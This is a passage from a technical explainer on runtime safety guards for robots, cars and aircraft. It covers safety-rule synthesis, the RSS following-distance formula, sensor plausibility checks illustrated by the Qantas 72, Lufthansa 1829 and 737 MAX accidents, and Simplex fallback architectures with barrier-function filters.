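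| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No action | No action |
| Just below the limit | Lock the arm | Brake |
| Above the limit | Lock the arm | Catastrophic: the rules make this unreachable |

A person could have worked out this rule by hand. Sterela's rule against collisions was a harder test because the robot has to pass very close to lamps without going near people. Its two original lasers could not distinguish a low lamp from something tall, so the design needed another laser on the arm that carries the light sensor. A full stop would have halted the robot at every lamp, so the team added an intervention that prevents the robot from turning further towards the lamps but lets it drive on. With a single obstacle, the model had 16 warning states, and SMOF found a solution.

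The tool's largest problem was a more realistic model with several obstacles of different sizes, which had 94 warning states. The thorough search could not finish in a reasonable time. A faster search took four minutes and found no solution, although one existed. Masson's team wrote the rules by hand, based on the simpler model, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive.

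SMOF handles each safety condition separately, and rules that are safe alone can conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and speed up when it is too close to the one behind. In heavy traffic, both rules can apply at once. A last step therefore merges the models and checks for incompatible interventions. Sterela's four sets of rules passed this check.

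LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* adds a livestock-feeding robot from the company Kuhn to the list of applications. It also reports that when the tool finds no solution, the cause is often the default permissiveness requirement, which is very demanding. For example, the Kuka robot may never need to drive fast with its arm folded to do its job. Later versions of the tool let engineers specify which abilities the robot needs to keep, and help them find out why a search failed.

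These case studies are convincing evidence that searching for rules helps the design process, because the search exposed a missing laser and missing interventions while Sterela could still change the robot. They are weaker evidence that the rules prevent accidents, because the proofs apply to models. SMOF assumes that braking works if it starts at the edge of the margin. Someone has to calculate that margin separately, and if they assume a dry floor, the robot can hit an obstacle on a wet one even though the proof is valid.

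### A rule set for cars

A car shares the road with other moving vehicles, and a guard that kept enough room to stop for every one of them would be unusable in traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write rules for this situation. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns principles such as "do not hit the car in front" and "do not cut in recklessly" into formulas.

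The formula for following another car gives the smallest safe gap, d, as

d = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst during the rear car's response time t, namely that it is still accelerating at a rate c. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car meanwhile brakes as hard as B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the front car's.

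Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour). Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 metres per second squared, the rear car's braking 4 and the front car's 8. The gap is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. A safety bag could enforce this without knowing how the car plans its route.

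RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, given its definition of blame. It cannot ensure that the car is never in one, because others may drive into it. Supporters see this as the only kind of guarantee that is possible on a public road. The definition may still not match what a court or a passenger would want. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, it has braked much harder than B. The rear car then needs its full stopping distance of 97 metres but has only 58, even though it followed the rules.

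The result also depends heavily on numbers that the formula does not supply. If the developer assumes that the rear car will brake at 8 metres per second squared, like the front one, the gap shrinks from 58 metres to 16. If the road is wet and the figure is 3, the gap grows to 86. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast objected that braking depends on the road surface, slopes and bends, all of which can change during a stop. Allowing for the worst case can make the car much less able to drive normally, and in some situations no gap gives a guarantee.

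They also extended the formula, because the original compares only where the two vehicles stop. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second may be following a loaded lorry travelling at 20. If the car brakes at 9 metres per second squared and the lorry at only 4, each needs 50 metres to stop. Ignoring response time, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the car gains 10 metres on the lorry in the first two seconds of braking, so if the gap were less than 10 metres, it would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

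RSS is still useful because its assumptions are written down as numbers, so critics could find these problems with arithmetic. Nobody can do that for a neural network that has learned to keep its distance. But it is better to treat the formula as a template and put most of the effort into justifying the values that go into it.

### Hazards, sensors and margins

A safety bag protects only against hazards that someone thought of. In safety-argument templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the claim that a component meets its requirements from the claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, which needs its own justification. Proving a guard's code correct supports only the first claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to list "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false, and one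 of their examples is that the analysis has left out certain hazards.

In 2017, a Knightscope security robot patrolling office buildings in Washington fell down a flight of steps into a fountain. To prevent this, a safety bag would have needed a separate rule about the ground ahead and a sensor pointed at it. A rule about the distance to the nearest obstacle could not have prevented the fall, whatever its margin, because a descending staircase puts nothing in front of a forward-facing laser.

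The rules can also fail when their sensors are wrong. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. The 1-metre allowance in the factory example covers small errors in the laser's measurements. If the beam passes over someone lying on the floor, the laser may report 40 clear metres, an error too large for any reasonable allowance. In 2016, the same model of Knightscope robot failed to detect a toddler who had fallen over at a Californian shopping centre, and it drove into him and slightly injured him. Better perception would help, but it often adds a learned component to the guard.

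Larger margins reduce some of these risks but restrict the robot's movement. Suppose the factory robot's engineers always assume that the floor is wet and that any object might be a person walking towards the robot. At full speed, the threshold rises from 17 metres to 29, which may be tolerable in an open yard. The effect is much worse close to objects, because the fixed allowances don't shrink as the robot slows down. The robot is limited to 2.2 metres per second when something is 5 metres ahead, and to about 0.15 metres per second at 2 metres. Below 1.84 metres it is not allowed to move forward at all, so it can never reach a loading bay.

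The engineers then have to change something other than the margin. They could fit a sensor that recognises the loading bay, or let the guard limit the robot to walking pace near the bay instead of stopping it. Both cost money, and anything added to the guard has to be as reliable as the rest of it. They could also weaken the safety goal to allow a gentle bump at the loading bay.

The same choice arose with Kuka's robot, which carried open boxes of parts. The rule was never to tilt a box too far. The guard could stop the arm from rotating, but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. At first the team weakened the rule to apply only outside the storage area, because the industrial partner judged that parts falling inside it would drop only a short way and do little harm. Later they enabled the guard to lock the gripper, which let them restore the original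 rule.

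## Setting reasonableness checks on sensor readings and outputs

Safety margins cannot absorb large sensor errors, so designers use reasonableness checks to catch them before the system acts on the readings. A reading that passes is credible but may still be wrong.

Angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets an aircraft's wing, is a useful example because false readings of it have caused several accidents. An airliner usually cruises at two or three degrees. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure the angle. Some airliners have software that pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too high, so a false high reading can put an aircraft into a dive when its true angle is safe.

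### Six kinds of check

A range check compares a reading with fixed limits. If designers accept angle-of-attack readings from −10 to +30 degrees, the check rejects a reading of 50 but passes a false reading of 26. Narrower limits would catch more errors, but the limits must allow every value a working sensor could produce, including the high angles in a real stall, when pilots most need stall protection.

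A rate check limits how fast a reading may change, as in the Ariane 5 example. If the true angle cannot change faster than 20 degrees a second, a jump from 2 to 26 degrees between readings 0.04 seconds apart fails. A slow drift passes, and so does a frozen sensor, because its reading doesn't change. Gaps in the data also weaken the check. If the software has accepted no reading for 1.2 seconds, the true angle could have moved by 24 degrees, so the same jump passes.

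A history check uses more of the past. It might reject any reading more than 3 degrees from the average of the last two seconds. It can also check for a frozen sensor, because a vane in moving air is never quite still. Slow drift still passes the check. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 degrees a second, its reading is 6 degrees wrong after a minute but only about 0.1 degrees from the average, which drifts with it. In *SoK*, a survey of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, Bulusu (2025) warns that drift may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate.

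Comparing sensors with each other catches drift unless they drift together. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but not identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the median, or middle value. If the readings are 2.3, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the median is 2.3, while the mean is 18.4. The threshold for disagreement can't be very small, because working sensors also differ. For example, when an aircraft slips sideways, vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage measure different angles. The main weakness of comparison is that two sensors with the same error outvote a correct one.

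A physical model can use other kinds of measurement to expose sensors that agree on a wrong value. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the aircraft's climb angle. If the nose is 3 degrees up and the aircraft is holding its altitude, the angle of attack should be about 3 degrees. Gyroscopes and air-pressure sensors supply these figures without using the vanes. But a vertical gust makes the estimate briefly wrong, and some models go out of date. Bulusu gives the example of a drone whose payload changes how it responds to its motors. A check based on the drone's old weight could reject good readings or accept bad ones.

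The last kind of check works backwards from a calculation's result to see whether it gives the original input. The factory robot's program might calculate the highest speed from which the robot can stop within the distance its laser measures. For 15 clear metres on a dry floor, the answer is 10 metres per second. A second routine puts this speed into the stopping-distance formula and should get 15 metres back. If a programming mistake had produced 12 metres per second, the second routine would return 20.4 metres, and the mismatch would reveal the mistake.

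Reversing a calculation is the strictest way to test it, but doing so doesn't test the input. If the laser measures 15 metres to a wall that is 8 metres away, the reversal gives back the same wrong 15. Many calculations also can't be reversed. Nobody can recover two readings from their average, or a photograph from the label "pedestrian", so image recognition needs its own checks.

### Thresholds and persistence

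Most of these checks have a threshold, and noise will sometimes make a healthy signal cross it. Suppose a sensor produces 100 samples a second and each healthy sample has a 0.001 probability of crossing the threshold. A check that reacts to single samples will then give about 360 false alarms in an hour, from 360,000 samples.

Designers usually deal with this by adding a persistence filter, which reacts only when several samples in a row exceed the limit. If exceedances are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion. That gives about one false alarm every 2,800 hours. Waiting for two more samples delays the reaction by 0.02 seconds, in which the factory robot travels 20 centimetres at full speed.

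Real noise is seldom independent from one sample to the next. A gust or a burst of electrical interference can last for many samples. Suppose the fraction of samples that exceed the limit is still 0.001, but after each exceedance the next sample has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit too. The 360 exceedances an hour then come in about 180 runs, with an average length of two. A quarter of the runs last at least three samples, so the filter gives 45 false alarms an hour, about 125,000 times the rate in the first calculation.

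A longer filter can make up for this. With the same 50% chance, the designers would need 20 samples in a row to get back to 0.0004 false alarms an hour. At 90%, they would need about 110, and the robot would travel 11 metres before the check reacted. The designers therefore have to set the filter's length using recordings of the real signal in bad conditions.

Raising the threshold avoids the delay but permanently lets larger errors through. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, a threshold of about 1.6 degrees gives the original 360 false alarms an hour. Raising it to about 3.1 degrees reduces that to 0.0004 an hour without any filter. But the second figure relies on the extreme tail of the distribution, and Bulusu notes that real noise is rarely normal. Attackers can also make false signals look like the expected noise, and no threshold based on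 noise alone will catch those.

Persistence filters also miss errors that come and go. A sensor that repeatedly gives two bad samples and then a good one is wrong two-thirds of the time, yet it never triggers a rule that requires three bad samples in a row. A rule that triggers on any three bad samples in the last ten would catch it, but with independent noise it gives a false alarm about once in 77 hours, compared with once in 2,800 for the three-in-a-row rule.

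### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

The A330 has three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack vane. The flight control computers compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one reading differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. They used the median to control the aircraft for most other quantities, but for angle of attack they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the fuselage. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right, so in a sideslip both could be wrong,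 which would make the median wrong too.

Averaging sensors 1 and 2 still leaves half of any error in one of them, so Airbus added two protections. A rate limiter slowed sudden changes in the average. If either sensor differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average without applying the rate limiter or comparing the sensors with the median.

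Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 started to send short bursts of false data, or spikes. Its processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. One spike in angle of attack started a 1.2-second hold, as intended. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. A second spike was present when the hold ended. Sensor 1 then read 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 read 2.3, and the computers accepted the average of about 26. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls could not affect the aircraft's pitch.

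The existing range checks did not catch the fault. The air data unit checked the range of its outputs before the labels went wrong, and the spikes in angle of attack were within its limits anyway. The flight control computers would have switched off one of their two nose-down functions if the value they used had exceeded 30 degrees, but averaging had reduced the 50.6-degree spike to 26 degrees. The ATSB lists several checks that, in hindsight, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, including a range check on each separate reading and a check of angle of attack against pitch. In level cruise, this last check would have compared 50.6 degrees with an expected value of two or three.

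The gap in the filter came from an earlier fix. The first version of the software was the same as the smaller A320's and had no hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together and the computers rejected the correct sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the software and added the hold, choosing 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest time the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring. Its safety assessment of the new version found that false readings could cause a dive only if two air data units were wrong at once. Airbus put the probability of this below one in a billion per flight hour.

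Experience in service gave little warning of the problem. In 2006 the same unit produced false stall warnings for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path, because the filter handled those spikes. By the end of 2009, the A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and flight 72 was the only known case of this kind. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the problem by examining every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially during changes between modes.

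Airbus removed the hold and added a check that rejects a sensor if its readings oscillate or are inconsistent over time. This catches repeated spikes even when each is too short for the one-second rule. The maker of the air data unit also changed the persistence filter on the unit's wraparound test, which compares what the unit has sent with what it should have sent. The test now reacts after two consecutive failures instead of three. The maker also tried checking the labels on some outputs directly, but this slowed the unit's most frequent tasks.

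### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes froze on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. BFU (2015), an interim report by the German accident investigators, lists their readings as constant at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The third angle-of-attack sensor continued to work.

The flight control computers compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected a sensor that was too far from it. When two sensors are stuck at the same value, the correct one is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it crosses the threshold first. For example, if two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5, which is 1 degree from the stuck sensors and 2 degrees from the correct one. Comparing each reading with the median would also have rejected the correct sensor.

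The frozen readings were normal for that stage of the climb, but they became dangerous because the computers lowered the permitted angle as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rose. At Mach 0.675 the limit was 4.2 degrees, and the computers were using a value 0.3 degrees above it. As soon as the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the stall protection pushed the nose down. He pulled his sidestick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled out at about 27,000 feet.

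The computers rejected the correct sensor 62 seconds after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, so the rejection did not start the dive. While sensors 1 and 2 were available, the computers used only those two for control and used sensor 3 only for comparison. The frozen sensors had given constant readings for about seven minutes before the dive, but the true angle stayed too close to those readings to trigger the comparison.

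A check against a physical model might also have been late. Just before the dive, the nose was 4.5 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing at roughly 500 feet per minute. At a speed of around 210 metres per second, that is a climb angle of 0.7 degrees, so the angle of attack was about 3.8 degrees. This rough estimate ignores wind and a gentle turn, but it is within a degree of the frozen readings, and few designers would set the threshold that low. In the dive, the nose was 3.5 degrees down and the flight path was about 5.5 degrees down, so the angle of attack was about 2 degrees. By then the check could have shown that the two matching sensors were wrong. A check for frozen readings would have had a better chance of acting in time, provided it didn't also reject working vanes in smooth air.

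The crew found no procedure for their situation and had to hold the stick back continuously to stay level. They switched off air data unit 3, but that changed nothing, so they turned it on again. They exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians and, nearly an hour after the dive, switched off unit 2. The computers then changed to a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally.

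A month later, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened again, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory. Later orders dealt with the vanes. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) covers the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family, and a rule published by the US Department of Transportation requires a heating test on certain sensors. Better vanes make it less likely that two will freeze at once, but if two do, any simple vote among three sensors can still reject the correct one.

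### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX pushes the nose down at a high angle of attack when a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up. The aircraft has a vane on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but the original MCAS used only one, so it could not compare their readings. A House committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots could deal with any malfunction, when most did not know the system existed.

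One false high reading was enough to activate MCAS. Lion Air flight 610 took off in October 2018 with a faulty left sensor, according to the account of the accident investigation in Fear of Landing's *Lion Air 610* (2020). MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

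Boeing's *737 MAX software updates* describes repaired software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, according to Boeing's announcement as reproduced by Satcom Guru (2019). A sensor that reads 20 degrees too high can therefore no longer trigger MCAS while the other one is working. New display software must also alert the pilots when the sensors disagree, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

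Two sensors are enough here because the software can switch MCAS off when they disagree, without identifying which one is right. Losing MCAS for the rest of a flight is much less dangerous than having it activate falsely. On the Airbus aircraft, the software needs a third sensor to keep the stall protection working after one fails.

The comparison still misses some errors, such as two vanes that both read 10 degrees too high or a single vane that reads 5 degrees too high. Boeing therefore also had to restrict the output. FAA (2022) lists repeated MCAS commands and the system's authority over the aircraft's trim as safety issues separate from the reliance on one sensor. AVweb's *737 MAX* reports that the required changes limit the nose-down commands and the trim authority. These limits apply whatever the cause of a false activation, so they also cover errors that nobody thought to check for.

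Checks on the ground can find some faults before take-off. Lion Air had replaced a vane shortly before the accident, and Satcom Guru argues that turning a vane to known positions and checking its output against them would reveal an internal fault. A bent vane would pass this test, because its electronics would still report the position correctly, so someone would also have to look at the vane.

### Tests that a reviewer should demand

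The spike test should vary the length and spacing of spikes, because the upset on flight 72 depended on both. For a filter that samples every 0.04 seconds and has a longest timer of 1.2 seconds, a reviewer could ask for pairs of spikes with every length up to 1 second and every spacing up to 3 seconds. That makes 25 lengths and 75 spacings, or 1,875 combinations. With five spike sizes and 5 seconds of simulated flight per run, the tests take 13 hours even at real-time speed. The ATSB accepts that nobody can test a complete flight control system this thoroughly, but considers such an examination easier to justify for a small change or a safety-critical function. The pass criterion should be the largest error in the value the controller uses, since a filter can report every spike correctly and still let one reach the controller.

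A test for frozen sensors should freeze each sensor at a normal value while the simulated aircraft climbs, turns and changes speed, with the autopilot both on and off. If the aircraft stays at the same speed and height, the frozen reading remains correct and the software passes without detecting anything. On flight 1829, the readings became dangerous only when the aircraft accelerated.

Drift tests should cover a range of drift rates, and the important result is how large the error becomes before the software reacts. If one of two sensors drifts by 0.01 degrees a second and the threshold is 5.5 degrees, the comparison takes more than nine minutes to detect the drift. The designers have to show that the aircraft can safely use a reading that is almost 5.5 degrees wrong for as long as the flight lasts, because the drift might stop just short of the threshold. If they can't, the threshold is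 too high, even if lowering it would cause more false alarms.

These tests should also use recordings from rough flights, with real turbulence and interference. Clean simulated signals lack the correlated noise that makes persistence filters give false alarms, and designers who discover the false alarms later may be tempted to loosen a filter that has already passed review.

The remaining test gives two sensors the same error at the same time. This can be likely enough to matter if the sensors share a cause of failure. Suppose each vane freezes once in 100,000 flight hours and stays frozen for an hour. If the freezes are independent, a given pair will be frozen together about once in 10 billion hours, well within a target of once in a billion hours. If just one freeze in a hundred has a cause that also affects the other vane, the figure becomes once in 10 million hours, which misses the target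 by a factor of 100. Reviewers should ask what the sensors have in common, including their design, their position and the people who maintain them.

In 2008, six years before flight 1829, the same maintenance work had already disabled two vanes on an Airbus A320. Water entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before it took off from Perpignan in France for a series of in-flight checks. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the water froze soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. The crew later slowed down to test the stall protection, but it never activated. Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Max ogsa airbus har hatt sine problemer* (2019) quotes the French investigators' finding that the crew waited for it while the aircraft slowed to stall speed. The aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean.

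## Blocking an output and handing over to a fallback

On Qantas flight 72, the software correctly rejected the first false angle-of-attack reading, but what it did next caused the dive. Every guard that can reject an output needs a source for the replacement command, because a moving machine must receive one within a fraction of a second.

### Responses to a rejected output

A few outputs can be blocked without being replaced. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient is a component of the system that nobody can verify. If the pump ignores a request that would exceed a safe dose, the patient may be in pain but does not overdose.

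When the machine does need a value, the simplest choice is to hold the last good one. This works for short gaps because speeds and positions change little in a few hundredths of a second. It becomes dangerous when the situation changes during the hold. The factory robot from the earlier examples travels 5 metres if it holds a command of 10 metres per second for half a second. A hold therefore needs a time limit and a safe next step. Flight 72's software had a limit of 1.2 seconds but then accepted whatever reading came next.

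Clamping replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard clamping from smooth clamping. If the range is −1 to 1, a hard clamp turns 1.4 into 1 and leaves 0.9 alone. A smooth clamp based on the tanh function turns 1.4 into 0.89 and 0.9 into 0.72, so it avoids a sharp corner at the limit but also alters acceptable commands. Either kind can turn a corrupted command into a plausible one. For example, a speed command of 500 becomes a command for full speed. Clamping one command can also make it inconsistent with another. A robot that turns with a radius of 2 metres at 3 metres per second has to rotate at 1.5 radians per second. If the guard caps the rotation at 1 radian per second and leaves the speed alone, the radius grows to 3 metres and the robot may hit a wall.

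A guard can also substitute a value from another source. Sha's example is a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. Substitution is dangerous when the second source shares the first one's error, or when the rest of the system treats a rough estimate as a measurement.

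Switching to another controller replaces all the commands at once, but it fails if the new controller cannot handle the situation it inherits. Stopping is the most common last resort, but it can be dangerous. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, mention the fast lane of a motorway and the inside of a tunnel as places where a car should not simply stop. They conclude that the car's backup system must be able to drive to the roadside, which requires some perception and planning. Such a backup costs more than a brake and is harder to verify.

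### The time budget

Detection, decision, handover and the machine's physical response must all fit into the time left before harm. Suppose the factory robot is travelling at 10 metres per second when a trolley rolls into its path 20 metres ahead. Braking to a stop on a dry floor takes 10 metres, so everything before the brakes take effect must happen within the other 10 metres, which the robot covers in one second.

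| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: wait for the next laser scan, then confirm with two more | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Decision: compare the distance with the threshold | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Handover: the fallback takes control of the motors | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Delay before the brakes take effect | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Braking at 5 metres per second squared | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| Total | 2.65 | 16.5 |

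The robot stops 3.5 metres short of the trolley. If the fallback software takes an extra 0.6 seconds to start, the brakes take effect only 7.5 metres from the trolley and the robot hits it at 5 metres per second. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the backup therefore analyses the scene and plans a safe manoeuvre all the time, even though it seldom carries one out.

The figures should be worst cases, because the delay when the fallback is needed may be longer than average. The budget must also cover the persistence filters described earlier. Confirming with two more scans uses up 2 metres here, and the robot has room for that at 20 metres but not at 16. A human fallback is much slower than any of these steps, because a person has to look up and understand the scene before acting.

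### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a handover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois published in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The main controller performs well but is unverified. The fallback is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the system safe. A decision module, also verified, chooses which of them controls the machine.

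In Sha's solution, the decision module checks whether the fallback could still recover after the machine has carried out a command. A recovery block's acceptance test instead checks whether the result is correct, but Sha points out that there may be no way to tell this for a steering or engine command. The module rejects a command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it, even though it may be wrong. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older and simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, can handle.

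The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can recover. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet, although no controller can prevent the crash.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, define a state as recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe for ever. At fixed intervals, the decision module reads the current state and the main controller's command, and works out every state the system could reach before the next check. The main controller stays in charge only if none of these states is unsafe and the system is certain to be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

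Suppose the factory robot is moving at 8 metres per second, 7.5 metres from a wall, and the module checks it every 0.1 seconds. Assuming for simplicity that the brakes act at once, the robot needs 8²/10 = 6.4 metres to stop, so it is recoverable with 1.1 metres to spare. If the main controller commands it to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, then by the next check it will be moving at 8.2 metres per second and will need 6.72 metres to stop, but will have only 6.69 metres left. The fallback must therefore brake now, because at the next check it will be too late. If the main controller had commanded gentle braking instead, the robot would still have been recoverable at the next check and the module would not have intervened.

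A simpler module can ignore the command and assume the worst case. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version, in which engineers shrink the recoverable set by the greatest distance the state could move in one interval. This needs less computation, but the module would have braked in both of the robot's cases.

The proof that Simplex works is short. The system starts in a recoverable state, and the main controller continues only if the next check is certain to find another recoverable state. The fallback can therefore take over successfully at any check. But the proof assumes that the model of the machine is right and that the hardware works. On a wet floor, the robot needs 10.7 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, so the state that looked recoverable at 7.5 metres was not. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses part of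 this problem by adding a monitor for uncertainty about the machine's behaviour, which can also trigger the switch to the fallback. The fallback is designed to tolerate a class of physical failures.

For a braking robot, one formula gives the recoverable set. For an aircraft or a walking robot, engineers have to approximate it. They can compute all the states the system might reach, but Yang and colleagues note that the work tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. The results also include many states the system cannot reach, which makes the guard switch to the fallback needlessly. Yang and colleagues instead propose a barrier certificate, a formula whose value is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative at the start, and never rises while the fallback is in control. If such a formula exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state under the fallback. They tested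 the method on models of a water tank and of a car approaching a stop sign, both much simpler than an aircraft.

Another option is to simulate the fallback while the machine runs. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the current state is recoverable. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of such methods, identifies a shared weakness in how they judge the main controller's plan, because they do so by what the backup manoeuvre would do. A guard that can only brake blocks the warehouse robot's quick turn into a side aisle, even if the turn is safe. A second fallback that can swerve would make more states recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design that can switch between several fallbacks during a recovery. The engineers then have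 to verify each fallback and the rules for choosing between them.

### Switching back

Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres. Its guard hands control to a fallback at 115 metres, and the fallback descends at 1 metre per second. The main controller commands a climb at the same rate. If the guard returns control as soon as the drone is below 115 metres, the two controllers will alternate several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that switching too often can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

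One remedy, hysteresis, sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. If the drone has to descend to 105 metres before the main controller regains control, each controller flies it for ten seconds at a time. Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control so that the system can settle. Neither removes the reason for the first switch. If the main controller's goal is above the ceiling, the drone will keep climbing and descending until its battery runs low.

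Whether to switch back depends on what went wrong. Brief glare on a camera passes, but a damaged sensor will cause the same bad commands again. Törngren and colleagues hand control to the backup for a safe manoeuvre and mention returning it only as a possible extension. Without that extension, a car could have to wait at the roadside for assistance after a fault that lasted half a second.

Switching to the fallback can also be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists sudden transitions among the main difficulties of the classical design, and replaces the switch with a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands. Mixing requires care because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight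 into the pillar.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A minimal-change filter works on every command. It passes safe commands unaltered and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and must stay at least d_min away from it. Its current distance is d. The filter limits its speed towards the wall to

α(d − d_min)

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 1 per second, d is 3 metres and d_min is 1 metre, the limit is 2 metres per second. A request for 4 metres per second becomes 2, while a request for 1.5 passes unchanged. As the robot approaches, the limit falls. If it always drives at the limit, the distance to the 1-metre mark shrinks from 2 metres to 0.74 after one second and 0.1 after three. In theory the robot never reaches the mark.

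This is a simple example of a control barrier function, a quantity that must stay at or above zero for the system to be safe. Here the quantity is d − d_min, and the filter lets it fall no faster than in proportion to its current value.

The constant α has to be small enough for the brakes. A robot that follows the limit has to slow down at α times its speed, which is 2 metres per second squared in the example. If α were 2, the limit at 3 metres would be 4 metres per second, and following it would take 8 metres per second squared, more than the factory robot can manage. The formula also assumes that the robot starts below the limit. If the filter is switched on when the robot is 3 metres from the wall and already moving at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 2.7 metres to stop on a wet floor and ends up about 0.3 metres from the wall.

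Delays in updating the limit also matter. If the filter updates the limit every 0.1 seconds, the robot can cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance before the next update. If the updates stop and the robot holds its last command of 2 metres per second, it crosses the 1-metre mark after one second.

The advantage over a full stop is clearer when the robot moves in two directions. Suppose the main controller commands 4 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 metres per second and leaves the other unchanged, so the robot can still move along the wall towards a door. For machines with many joints or control surfaces, the filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the closest safe command. Sometimes the calculation fails or no safe command exists, so *Physical AI* (2026) requires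 such a filter to have its own fallback.

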